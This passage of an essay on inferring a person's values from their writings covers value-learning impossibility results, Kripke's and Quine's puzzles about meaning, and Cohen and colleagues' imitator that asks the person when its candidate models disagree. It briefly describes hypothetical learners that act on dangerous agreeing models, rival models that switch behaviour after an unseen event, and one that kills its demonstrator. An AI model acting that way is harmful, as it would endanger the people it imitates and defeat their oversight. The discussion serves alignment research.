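The sensible explanation is probably much longer than the absurd ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. It has to specify how far each decision falls short of what the person wanted, which takes a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of such a buyer has to include the size of the bias for each product. If the details came to 1,000 bits, a prior based on program length would make the sensible explanation about $2^{1000}$ times less probable than the absurd ones.

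Another of their results doesn't depend on that argument. Every planner has a negative, which does with a reward what the original would do with the opposite reward. Replacing a planner with its negative and flipping the sign of the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the model only a few symbols longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a researcher who loves good work and promotes it fairly well from one who hates good work and is hopeless at preventing it.

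Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a modeller could build a programming language in which the sensible explanation is a single character long and the absurd ones are enormous, but the modeller would have to know the sensible explanation first. Their result covers languages in which operations like "run this planner" and "flip this sign" are short, which includes any language people actually use.

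### When a modeller can ignore this

All five explanations in the table give the same 16 verdicts. Someone who only wants to know what the researcher would say about a proposal can use any of them or just copy the behaviour.

The choice of model matters when it has to keep the researcher's values and drop their mistakes. Suppose a funder wants to rank 1,000 proposals by the researcher's values. If the 16 combinations are equally common, about 250 proposals have a famous author and no mechanism. The funder should reject all 250 if the researcher's preference for famous authors is a mistake, and approve them if the researcher values fame as well as mechanism. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result that, whatever policy an AI system adopts, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible one. The person's behaviour doesn't rule out that reward function.

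With an ordinary corpus, the same ambiguity can also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the researcher reads a convincing study showing that reviewers overrate famous authors. A researcher who had been unintentionally swayed by fame would probably try to correct for it, while one who wanted to support famous people would keep favouring them. A complete record would include the verdicts given after reading the study, but a corpus that ends earlier doesn't. So a modeller who infers the researcher's values and predicts from them can be wrong about new problems, even though those values fit every old verdict.

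### Assumptions that can break the tie

People judge each other's motives and mistakes every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them as much as to a program, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn by observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because the assumptions concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a program given a few mild ones could infer the rest from data.

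The most common assumption in the field is *noisy rationality*, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person:

$$P(a) \propto e^{V(a)}.$$

Under noisy rationality, better actions are always more likely than worse ones, so nobody can be anti-rational. The researcher must also have goals, because someone without any would choose at random, which the researcher plainly doesn't. But every regular habit then counts as a preference. If the researcher approves 95% of famous authors' proposals that have no mechanism, approval must be worth $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ units more to them than rejection. The assumption rules out the absurd explanations, but it also favours "wants both" over "dazzled by fame", whichever is true.

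Other methods assume that people have particular biases. Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred both people's preferences and their tendency to overweight the near future. For the researcher, a modeller might assume that famous names commonly distort reviewers' judgment, and that verdicts given without seeing the name are closer to what the reviewer wants. If the researcher would reject the same proposals when the names were hidden, "dazzled by fame" becomes a much better explanation. The complete record includes those verdicts, but it can't show that they reflect the researcher's real values.

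A complete record would also include the researcher's answer to a direct question, such as "Should the author's name have influenced you?" A modeller should normally use this evidence. But treating the answer as a report of the researcher's values, when it might be one more piece of behaviour to explain, is an assumption that isn't always safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

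People also differ in how they judge others. Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A model of a researcher with the mistakes removed will therefore partly reflect the judgment of whoever decided what the mistakes were.

If a person has goals and reasons about them, the shortest program for their behaviour might have one part for the goals and another for the reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't rule this out. A modeller who found that program could examine its structure as well as its length. A prior based on length alone would still fail, and nobody knows whether a human being's shortest program would be divided this way. But the possibility suggests that evidence about how a person arrives at their answers could help where the answers themselves can't.

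### Plus and quus

Whether an answer is a mistake often depends on which rule the person was trying to follow. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that someone was following one rule and not another. The book is about an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out his example. Imagine that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, and that to be consistent you should have answered 5:

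$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum you have ever done fits both addition and the rival rule. This resembles Goodman's grue problem, but that problem is about what to expect next. Kripke's sceptic lets you remember everything you ever did and thought, and asks which of those facts made addition the rule you were following.

You might say you were following a more basic rule, which was to combine a heap of $x$ marbles with a heap of $y$ marbles and count the result. As Dorst recounts, the sceptic then claims that by "count" you meant "quount". To quount is to count normally, unless the heap was made by joining two heaps and one of them had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule you offer in the same way.

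A similar problem can arise for a researcher without any sceptic. Suppose the researcher has written for thirty years that they accept only "rigorous" work, and people had checked and understood every proof the researcher praised. Then a program produces a proof that a computer has checked and nobody understands. It isn't obvious whether "rigorous" covers this proof, because "correct beyond doubt" and "checked by someone who understood it" both fit how the researcher used the word for all thirty years.

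### Would the researcher's dispositions fix the rule?

Perhaps what you meant depends on what you were disposed to say, including in cases that never came up. On this view, you meant plus if you would have answered 125, and what the researcher meant by "rigorous" depends on whether they would have called the computer's proof rigorous. A complete record of behaviour would list all such dispositions.

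Kripke's first answer is that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so nobody has a disposition to add them. A rule that matches addition for every number you could handle, and gives 5 for all the others, fits your dispositions as well as addition does. One can reply that you would give the right sum if you had a bigger brain and enough time. Kripke thought that nobody knows what such a person would do, and that they might go insane or start to follow a quus-like rule.

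Simon Blackburn offered a better version of the reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). A glass on Earth is fragile enough to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps people likewise have dispositions to respond in situations they could never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could arrive on Alpha Centauri unchanged, while a person who could add those numbers would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this shows she has the potential to be world champion.

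Boghossian's point applies to a question that people are likely to ask a person-model: what would a researcher conclude after a thousand years of thought? No human can think for that long, so someone would have to decide how to change the researcher to make it possible, for instance how much they forget and whom they talk to. Different decisions could lead to different conclusions, and the researcher's present dispositions may not favour any of them.

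Kripke's second answer is that dispositions include errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Smith, who always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine which rule she follows, then she is correctly following some unusual rule. We can say that she is adding badly only if we already know that she means to add. The same problem arises in separating a planner from a reward. Smith is either a poor adder or a perfect follower of another rule, just as the second invented researcher is either a biased judge of mechanisms or an unbiased supporter of famous people.

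Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that we consider only what people do under normal conditions, when they are clear-headed, and ask which answer they overwhelmingly give as they do more sums. This deals well with occasional slips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a different rule, but regularly slipped into giving the ordinary sum, would have the same dispositions under those conditions. To exclude that person, we would have to count meaning addition as one of the normal conditions. The objection is far-fetched for sums, but researchers commonly make systematic errors even when clear-headed, as when a reviewer consistently favours famous names.

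His last answer, which he thought the most important, is that a meaning fixes what you *should* say, while a disposition concerns only what you *would* say. But predicting the researcher only requires knowing what they would say. If they would call the computer's proof rigorous, a model is right to predict that, whatever "rigorous" meant to them before.

Kripke didn't accept that nobody means anything. On the solution he finds in Wittgenstein, we may say that someone means plus if their answers agree with ours in enough cases. That works for 68 + 57, where the community agrees on the answer, but a problem that is new to everyone has no settled practice for the researcher to agree with. George Wilson instead concludes from the puzzle that what we mean by a word is settled only over time. Critics reply that his view faces the same sceptical challenge. It is still rather plausible as a description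 of researchers, since someone who has never met a proof that nobody understands may decide what rigour requires only when they first meet one.

### Rival translations

Quine argued in 1960 that a complete record of speech wouldn't fix what people mean. His example was a linguist, working without an interpreter, among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. The linguist can observe what speakers say and test which sentences they accept in which situations. Quine claimed that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers would ever say and still translate many sentences in ways that aren't equivalent. Darmstadter, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, notes that one translation of a sentence could even be true and the other false, and that this makes trouble for our ordinary idea of belief. If a speaker sincerely accepts such a sentence,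 under one manual they have a true belief and under the other a false one.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine claimed that there is no determinate meaning to find, not that the right translation manual is hard to find.

This problem doesn't affect a person-model that answers in the researcher's own words, since both manuals fit every word the researcher would say. It arises when a modeller restates the researcher's views in terms the researcher never used. The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley wrote that "dephlogisticated air" was good to breathe. If we translate the term as "oxygen", much of what he wrote about it is true. If we translate it as "air with the phlogiston taken out", most of it isn't about anything, because phlogiston doesn't exist. The illustration is loose, because Quine had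 in mind manuals that no evidence could separate, and historians may have good reasons to prefer one of these translations. But if we asked a model of Priestley what he believed about oxygen, its answer would depend partly on the translation.

### Two successful interpreters

Quine's translators agree about everything the speaker would do, but in *Real Patterns* (1991) Daniel Dennett imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who don't. Each has an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts agree in outline but not on every point, and the two men bet on what she will do.

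Dennett gives no numbers, so suppose each man makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. They might both be right 70 times, both be wrong 10 times, and disagree 20 times, with each right in 10 of the disagreements. If one of them could tell in advance which disagreements he would get wrong, he could improve his account. Dennett supposes neither can, because there is no pattern in who is right. Each man treats his own failures as noise, and each profits from betting on his predictions. Even when they disagree about something as serious as whether Ella will kill herself, Dennett doesn't think the outcome has to show which man had the better account of her mind.

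Dennett concludes that both patterns could be equally real, and that no deeper fact would make one of them the correct description of Ella's beliefs. Davidson, who also accepted Quine's thesis, had compared rival accounts of a mind to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison is too simple, because the choice of temperature scale never changes a prediction, while the choice between rival accounts of a mind can.

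His example combines two questions that a modeller should keep apart. The first is who is right about each of the 20 disputed bets, and it has an answer because Ella will do one thing or the other. A complete record of her behaviour would contradict each man's account in 20 cases, and a model that matched the record would be more accurate than either account. The second question, which of the two imperfect summaries gives her actual beliefs, has no answer. If two short descriptions of a researcher are each right about 80% of unseen problems, a modeller can choose the more convenient one while admitting that each is wrong about a fifth of the time.

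### What the brain could settle

The opposing view is that there is a fact about what a person thinks, and that it is in the brain. Dennett attributes a strong version to Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. On this view, what we see of a person's beliefs comes from a clean hidden process with noise added. Dennett compares it to a program that draws perfect black and white bars and then scatters dots over them. Anyone who could read the program would know the exact bars. But he also shows that a different process, which starts with vague clusters of dots and sharpens them, produces almost the same picture with no perfect bars behind it. The regularity in someone's opinions could come from either kind of process.

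A weaker version, which Quine accepted, needs no clean hidden process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought that a disposition is a physical state. A glass is fragile because of its structure, whether or not anyone drops it. Similarly, a person's readiness to agree with a sentence is a state of their nerves, and such states make most statements about what someone believes true or false. If that is right, a researcher's brain may already determine whether they would approve a proposal that has a proof but no mechanism, even if nothing they wrote reveals it.

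This view seems right for most unseen problems, but the brain determines an answer only together with the circumstances, such as the wording of the question and what the person read that morning. People don't always give the same answer twice, so for many questions a model has to match the probability of each possible answer.

Evidence from the brain might also help to separate mistakes from values, which behaviour alone couldn't do. If a famous name made the second researcher misread the argument and see an explanation that wasn't there, that would be good evidence of a bias. If instead the researcher read the argument correctly and then gave separate weight to the author, "wants both" would be more plausible. This still assumes that misreading is a defect, but few people would object to that.

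Knowing the mechanism may not always settle which model is right. Dennett describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do, but think it is running different programs and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks the question of which program it is really running has no answer. If a pocket calculator gives 28 for 19 + 19, we can ask what the manufacturer intended, but nobody designed the researcher. Natural selection is the closest thing to a designer, but as Armstrong and Mindermann say, human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

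### Not knowing the answer, and there being none

When two models disagree, either there is an answer that the modeller doesn't know or there is no answer. Philosophers call the second case *indeterminacy*. The disagreement between "has a proof" and "explains the mechanism" is most likely a case of ignorance. If the researcher would approve 95% of proposals that have a proof and no mechanism, the "explains the mechanism" model is wrong today, even if the researcher dies before seeing one and nobody finds out. A modeller who doesn't know this can sensibly give the model a 30% chance of being right.

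Even when a researcher hasn't made up their mind, there is a fact about how often they would approve such proposals, though the case can look indeterminate. Suppose they would approve half the time, depending on small things like the order in which they read the proposals. Both models are then equally wrong. They give 95% probability to opposite verdicts, so each has an average log loss of about 2.2 bits per verdict, against 1 bit for a model that gives each verdict 50%.

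In other cases the question itself is incomplete. Quine gave the example of Julius Caesar in charge of the Korean War. "He would use the atom bomb" and "he would use catapults" seem equally plausible but can't both be true. The answer depends on whether we imagine Caesar with a modern general's knowledge or his own. The same problem arises if we ask what a researcher who died in 1990 would say about today's language models. One person-model might answer as the researcher would have on waking up today, and another as they would have after keeping up with the field's papers since 1990. Neither is wrong just because it disagrees with the other. Even if we specify that the researcher kept up with the field, we haven't said which papers they would have read or whom they would have argued with, and their brain in 1990 can't have fixed all of that.

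Finally, two models can agree on every answer and disagree about which answers were mistakes. Neither makes a wrong prediction, so to call one wrong about the researcher's values, a modeller has to give a standard for separating the researcher's errors from their preferences. Two reasonable standards might lead to different decisions on the 250 proposals from famous authors. If neither the researcher's own reflection nor anything in their brain favours one standard, there may be no fact about what the researcher really wanted. The funder would still have to approve or reject the proposals, but couldn't claim that the standard they chose was the researcher's own.

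## What can be done when equally good models disagree?

When two person-models fit the corpus equally well but disagree about a new proposal, a modeller learns that the writings leave the answer open. This is useful because one verdict from the researcher on such a proposal shifts the odds between the models by 19 to 1, while a verdict on a proposal where they agree leaves the odds unchanged. Cohen and colleagues, whose Bayesian imitator was discussed in connection with priors, based their whole method on this difference between agreement and disagreement.

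### A learner that asks when its models disagree

The program imitates a person, called the demonstrator, one decision at a time. It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each decision the demonstrator makes. It does not update on its own decisions, since they are not evidence about the demonstrator.

Before each decision the learner works out which models to keep in play. It ranks them from most to least probable. With $w_n$ as the current weight of the model in place $n$, it keeps that model if

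$$w_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_m,$$

that is, if the model has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. For each possible action $a$ in situation $x$, the learner then takes the lowest probability that any kept model gives. It performs $a$ on its own with that probability and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator:

$$q(a) = \min_{m \text{ kept}} P(a \mid x, m), \qquad P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a q(a).$$

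Suppose the learner has kept two equally likely models of the invented researcher, "has a proof" and "explains the mechanism". For a proposal with both features, both models give "approve" 0.95 and "reject" 0.05. The minimums are 0.95 and 0.05, which add up to 1, so the learner never asks. For a proposal that has a proof but doesn't explain the mechanism, one model gives "approve" 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05. The minimums are both 0.05, which add up to 0.1, so the learner asks 90% of the time.

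With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the researcher's first approval lowers the weight of "explains the mechanism" to 5%. That is still above the threshold, so the learner keeps asking 90% of the time. A second approval lowers the weight to about 0.3%, so the learner drops that model, uses "has a proof" alone and stops asking. Slips could eliminate the right model, since the researcher goes against their own rule 5% of the time, but the chance of that in this example is only about 0.3%.

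Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the true model ever being dropped is at most $\alpha$ divided by its prior weight, or 2% in the example. They also show that the learner asks less and less often, though it may never stop completely, and that its own choices come to match the demonstrator's as long as the true model is kept. An event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator making every decision remains unlikely with the learner in charge, provided that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Unlike earlier guarantees for imitation, this one doesn't assume that the learner can start afresh after each attempt, so it suits a researcher's career, which can't be restarted.

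They also ran a toy version. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Each client wants each of four features (a Michelin star, for example) with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes $3^{12}$, or about half a million, possible models. Over 32,768 time steps, the learner asked the demonstrator about 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client quit. Only three steps in eight involve a client, so the learner asked on about 4% of the decisions.

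That is a good result, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. For the toy run's settings, the proven limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is around $10^{50}$. The proof shows that the asking dies down eventually, and the toy run shows that it can die down quickly with half a million simple models that include the true one.

### What the method needs

The true model has to be on the list. Suppose the list has only "has a proof" and "explains the mechanism", but the researcher approves anything with at least one of the two. If the first two proposals have a proof and no mechanism, the researcher approves both, and the learner drops "explains the mechanism". When a proposal arrives with a mechanism and no proof, the learner rejects it 95% of the time without asking, though the researcher would have approved it 95% of the time. If the list had also included "has at least one",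 the learner would have asked, because that model would still be tied with "has a proof" and the two would disagree about the new proposal.

The paper's first author had introduced the method in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). There he argued that the condition is easier to meet for imitation than for modelling the whole world, because the imitator can be bigger than the person. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a critique from the same year, disputes this. It argues that even if a person's behaviour were completely determined, a list long enough to contain an exact copy of one brain would have at least $10^{100}$ entries, on the very cautious assumption of 100 neurons with ten relevant states each. The paper itself concedes that a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

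Other researchers who study imitation have the same difficulty. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that the assumption can fail even when a robot learns from a person who steered a robot of the same make and model. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) still lists the assumption as a limitation, though it cites a 2025 method for a single imitator that doesn't need it.

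Someone also has to choose $\alpha$, which should be a few orders of magnitude below the true model's weight, but nobody knows that weight. In the example of the forty verdicts, 256 rules fit equally well. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 would keep only 100 of them, chosen arbitrarily, so the true rule would have a 39% chance of being kept. Koen Holtman raised this problem in the discussion of michaelcohen's post, using an example with ten billion tied models, and the reply was to make $\alpha$ small enough.

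A small $\alpha$ has a drawback, because it also keeps grue-like rivals. On a prior based on program length, "until 2027" was about 11,000 times less probable than "always". An $\alpha$ of one in a thousand excludes "until 2027" at once, but the toy run's $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$ would keep it, along with a similar rival for every other date in the next thirty years. On almost any day, one of those rivals would depart from the researcher's habit, so the learner would keep asking about nearly every problem.

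Such rivals can also be built around events instead of dates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, take any model of a person and construct a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and differently afterwards. The variant's program is longer only by a description of the event and the new behaviour, and no data from before the event lowers its weight relative to the original. They also prove that there is nearly always some simple event that has never happened and is still to come. For a researcher, it might be the first proof that a computer has checked but nobody understands. They recommend an imitator that asks for help in such cases, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, so they couldn't test it on a language model.

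The last requirement is that the person answers. In Holtman's example, the learner kills the demonstrator by taking an action that the wrong models agree on. It keeps asking, gets no response, treats the silence as the demonstrator's choice, and ends up correctly predicting that the demonstrator will do nothing. Similarly, a modeller whose researcher has stopped replying to emails should not treat the silence as an answer.

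### How many questions would it take?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a case in the forum discussion where the learner has to ask about every decision. There are $N$ models, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. On each decision, one model disagrees with all the others. The dissenter is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the correct model and the others all agree on a disastrous choice. Nobody can tell in advance which decision that is, so the learner has to ask about all $N$. The number of questions then grows in proportion to $1/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true model, and $w$ is tiny for a model of a human being.

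michaelcohen called this situation preposterous as a picture of the real world, at least at the start. If half the models confidently predict one answer and half the other, a single answer nearly doubles the weight of the truth, so even a tiny weight grows fast. The 256 tied rules behave like this. Christiano's answer was that the easy phase has to end if some of the models match the person almost perfectly and depart only on one rare occasion. He seems right about that, since those models are the grue-like ones, and no ordinary question separates them.

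Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a way to limit the number of questions when answers are yes or no and nobody makes mistakes. She assumes that the dangerous models together have at most some small prior weight $\varepsilon$. The learner asks only if the support for the two answers is within $\varepsilon$ of equal, and otherwise gives the better supported answer. The number of questions is roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the least weight the true model could have. A modeller could do something similar by grouping all the arbitrary-date rivals, giving the group a total probability of, say, one in a thousand, and ignoring disagreements that come only from that group. The modeller still has to judge which rivals are silly, but has now written that judgment down as a number that others can dispute.

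*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* also objects that any model the learner keeps can trigger a question by disagreeing with the others, so a bad model could make the learner ask at the worst moment, such as when a self-driving car needs to swerve. The paper treats this as the fatal objection. It matters much less for a model of a person that gives opinions on research proposals, because a badly timed question takes only a few minutes of the researcher's time.

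### Choosing the questions

The learner waits for problems to arrive. A modeller with an hour of the researcher's time can do better by searching for the problems that best separate the models. Statisticians measure how much an answer would help by its expected information. If models $m$ have weights $w_m$ and give approval the probabilities $p_m$, it is

$$I = H\Big(\sum_m w_m p_m\Big) - \sum_m w_m H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

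For the proof and mechanism models at even odds, a proposal with only one of the features gives $1 - 0.29$, or about 0.71 bits. A proposal with both gives zero. So does a proposal with a 50% chance of approval under both models, because neither outcome would favour either model. Picking the cases where a single model's prediction is least certain can therefore waste the researcher's time.

Two proposals, one with a proof but no mechanism and one with a mechanism but no proof, are enough to tell the four ordinary rules apart if the researcher makes no slips. Approving only the first points to "has a proof", and approving only the second points to "explains the mechanism". A researcher who rejects both requires both features, and one who approves both accepts either.

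Experiments in which robots and cars learned by imitating people support the general approach. Cohen and colleagues cite one in which the learner deferred to the person whenever several copies of it disagreed enough, which made it more robust. In another, the learner asked several questions in a row once its estimated error passed a threshold, because people find it easier to answer a batch than to be interrupted constantly. It needed more answers in total but interrupted less often, which is probably the right trade-off for a busy researcher too.

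It is better to present the questions as real proposals than to ask "do you care more about proofs or mechanisms?" In Park and colleagues' study, people's accounts of themselves helped to predict their survey answers but not how they behaved in games with real stakes. A direct question is still cheap, and there is a more careful way to use it. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* starts from a set of labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow. "A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "lots of white pixels in the bottom half" fit the labels equally well, and a network may well learn the second. The proposal is to write each hypothesis $z$ as text and search for the one that maximises

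$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z),$$

where $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the description and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is how likely they think label $y_i$ is for photograph $x_i$ if the description is right. People then use the winning text to label the new photographs.

Applied to a researcher, this would remove rules that nobody would believe of anyone. Colleagues couldn't use it to choose between the proof rule and the mechanism rule, since both sound sensible, but the researcher could read the two descriptions and reject one. The essay acknowledges that some skills are hard to put into words, and taste in research may be one of them. A researcher may agree with the description "approves anything with a proof" and then turn down the next proposal that has one.

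### Drafts, notes and later writings

The researcher may already have answered the question in private papers. Published reviews mostly contain verdicts on finished work, while private papers can include verdicts on the same proposal at two stages. Suppose the researcher rejected a proposal that had a proof, then accepted it a year later when the only change was an added explanation of the mechanism. That pair of verdicts distinguishes a model in which proofs persuade the researcher from one in which mechanisms do, as well as a question designed for the purpose would. Notes made while reading can also help. Someone who writes "convinced" beside the proof, before reaching the pages on mechanism, has shown that the proof was enough.

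*Sideloading* recommends writing down one's stream of thought without censoring it, and warns that published material often reflects only a public persona. But a sentence cut from a private draft may express either a real opinion that was too blunt to print or one the author had stopped believing. If a modeller thinks someone who relies on mechanisms is ten times more likely to write "the proof alone isn't enough for me", learning that the author deleted the remark may justify lowering that factor to two or three.

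The modeller can test the rival models without new material by splitting the writings by date, for example by building the models from everything up to 2018 and testing them on what came after. Only the later cases on which the models disagree help choose between them. If there are three such cases among 200 later verdicts, and two favour "has a proof" while one favours its rival, then one case on each side cancels out and the remaining case shifts the odds by 19 to 1 towards "has a proof".

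With a language model, the cutoff date has to apply to pretraining too. A model trained on web text up to 2026 has probably seen a well-known researcher's papers from 2020, so it can recall the later verdicts instead of predicting them. The test is then weak evidence of how the model would do on problems the researcher hasn't faced. An older language model avoids this problem but may be a worse imitator in general.

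### When the person can't answer

*Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes a model of Kiriluk, a Russian computational scientist who organised Moscow's first effective-altruism meetup and died suddenly in September 2022. Acquaintances built it in early 2026 from about 4,000 pages of material, including private messages, scientific papers and his mother's memories. He had kept no diaries. Several language models work together on each reply. The system updates a file of facts after every conversation, and this file takes priority over the original documents. The model needs manual correction every day, and corrections from six trusted people carry confidence weights between 0.8 and 1.0.

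His closest friend reported that the model conveys his style, slang and interests with high accuracy. The friend knew these things well, but matching them is the least useful kind of fit for telling apart rival models of someone's opinions.

Corrections can settle some questions. An early version of the model kept generating plans to finish an article that had appeared months before, and anyone who had seen the article could correct this. A friend can also recognise a phrase that Kiriluk would never have used. But if the model generates an opinion on a scientific result from 2025 and a friend objects that Kiriluk wouldn't have thought so, the friend is also predicting, using their own mental model of him. The friend's model may be better than the program's, but it may have the same gap if they only heard him discuss cases where two reasons supported the same conclusion.

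It would help to record whether each correction is testimony or a prediction. "He told me in 2021 that he wouldn't trust a proof he couldn't follow" is testimony about an event, so it can shift the odds between two models, although errors of memory weaken it. If a remark would have favoured one model by 19 to 1, and a friend gets the direction of such remarks wrong one time in five, the friend's report favours that model by only about 3.3 to 1. "He would have hated this" is a prediction and should go into a separate file. A system that puts both into one file of facts, and lets that file override the documents, will gradually turn into a model of what the six correctors think of him.

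The weights should also vary with the subject. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes learners that choose which teacher to ask, because a teacher can be good at some tasks and poor at others. A mother is probably the best source on her son's childhood, but probably not on his view of a statistical method. The modellers could measure how reliable each friend is on each subject by asking the friend to predict opinions in letters the friend has never read.

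A living researcher can't resolve every doubt either. When Turchin tested the model of himself, he could mark as false its output that he had been thinking about AI risk since the 1990s. The model also produced an explanation that surprised him, and he wasn't sure whether he would have given it.

Kiriluk's mother, who holds the rights to his data, gave permission for the project. The essay also relies on its author's guess that Kiriluk would have agreed. That guess itself comes from a model of him, applied to a question he never faced, and nobody can check it.

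### Models that agree wrongly

Each of these methods starts from a disagreement, so none of them, including the learner that keeps many models, will help if all the models give the same wrong answer. In the forum discussion, Evan Hubinger argued that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and probably more so as they grow. Vlad Mikulik worried that the top models found by any practical method would share errors. michaelcohen agreed that an ensemble of neural networks might have this problem and claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

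Suppose a modeller fine-tunes one language model twenty times on the forty verdicts, and all twenty versions approve a proposal that has a proof but no mechanism. Because they agree, the learner would never request a verdict on it, even though the approval may come entirely from the pretraining they share.

Kosoy suggested looking for the missing rival by training, for each prediction, another model to give the opposite answer, then comparing how long the two models take to train and how large their weights become. Here, the modeller would train a version that rejects the proposal and still fits all forty verdicts. If it fits them just as easily, the agreement of the twenty wasn't due to the corpus. The modeller should check that the new version also rejects similar proposals, because a large network can memorise one exception, which would make it a grue-like rival of little interest.

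If the researcher is available, the simplest protection against shared errors is to ask them about some proposals on which the models agree. If the models' shared answer matches the researcher's in all of 60 randomly chosen cases of agreement, the modeller can be about 95% confident that the models are wrong together in fewer than 5% of such cases. The sample has to include unusual proposals, because 60 ordinary ones would only confirm what the held-out verdicts had already shown.

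### What to report when nothing decides

Sometimes the researcher is dead or unwilling, the drafts are lost, and no later writing bears on the question. The honest result is then a set of answers with the assumption behind each one. For a proposal with a proof and no mechanism, it could look like this:

| Assumption about the researcher | Chance of approval | Support from outside the corpus | A verdict that would count against it |
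|---|---|---|---|
| goes by proofs | 95% | training as a mathematician | approval of a mechanism without a proof |
| goes by mechanisms | 5% | taste of close colleagues | approval of a proof without a mechanism |
| wants both | 5% | none | approval of either one alone |
| is content with either | 95% | none | rejection of either one alone |

People will still want one number, and the modeller can give it along with the prior that produced it. Someone who considers only the rules about proofs and mechanisms, and puts the odds at 4 to 1 for proofs, gets a 77% chance of approval. Someone with the opposite odds gets 23%. Reporting "between 23% and 77%, depending on whether training or colleagues matter more" shows the reader what the disagreement is about. An average of 50% hides the disagreement, and readers could mistake it for a prediction that this researcher would approve such proposals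 half the time. More evidence about the researcher wouldn't change that prediction, but a single old letter might change a 50% that comes from uncertainty about which rule is right.

The range covers only the models that somebody thought of, so the true answer may lie outside it. The modeller therefore has reason to state how they looked for rival models, including which language models they started from and whether they tried to train one that gives the opposite answer.

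A program can do the same thing with less detail. If there is nobody to ask, it can give no answer during the 90% of the time when Cohen and colleagues' learner would have asked. That is safer than guessing, and for many purposes the gaps are small. A funder with 1,000 proposals, of which 50 have a proof or a mechanism but not both, can use any of the four rules for the other 950 and send the 50 to a human reviewer.
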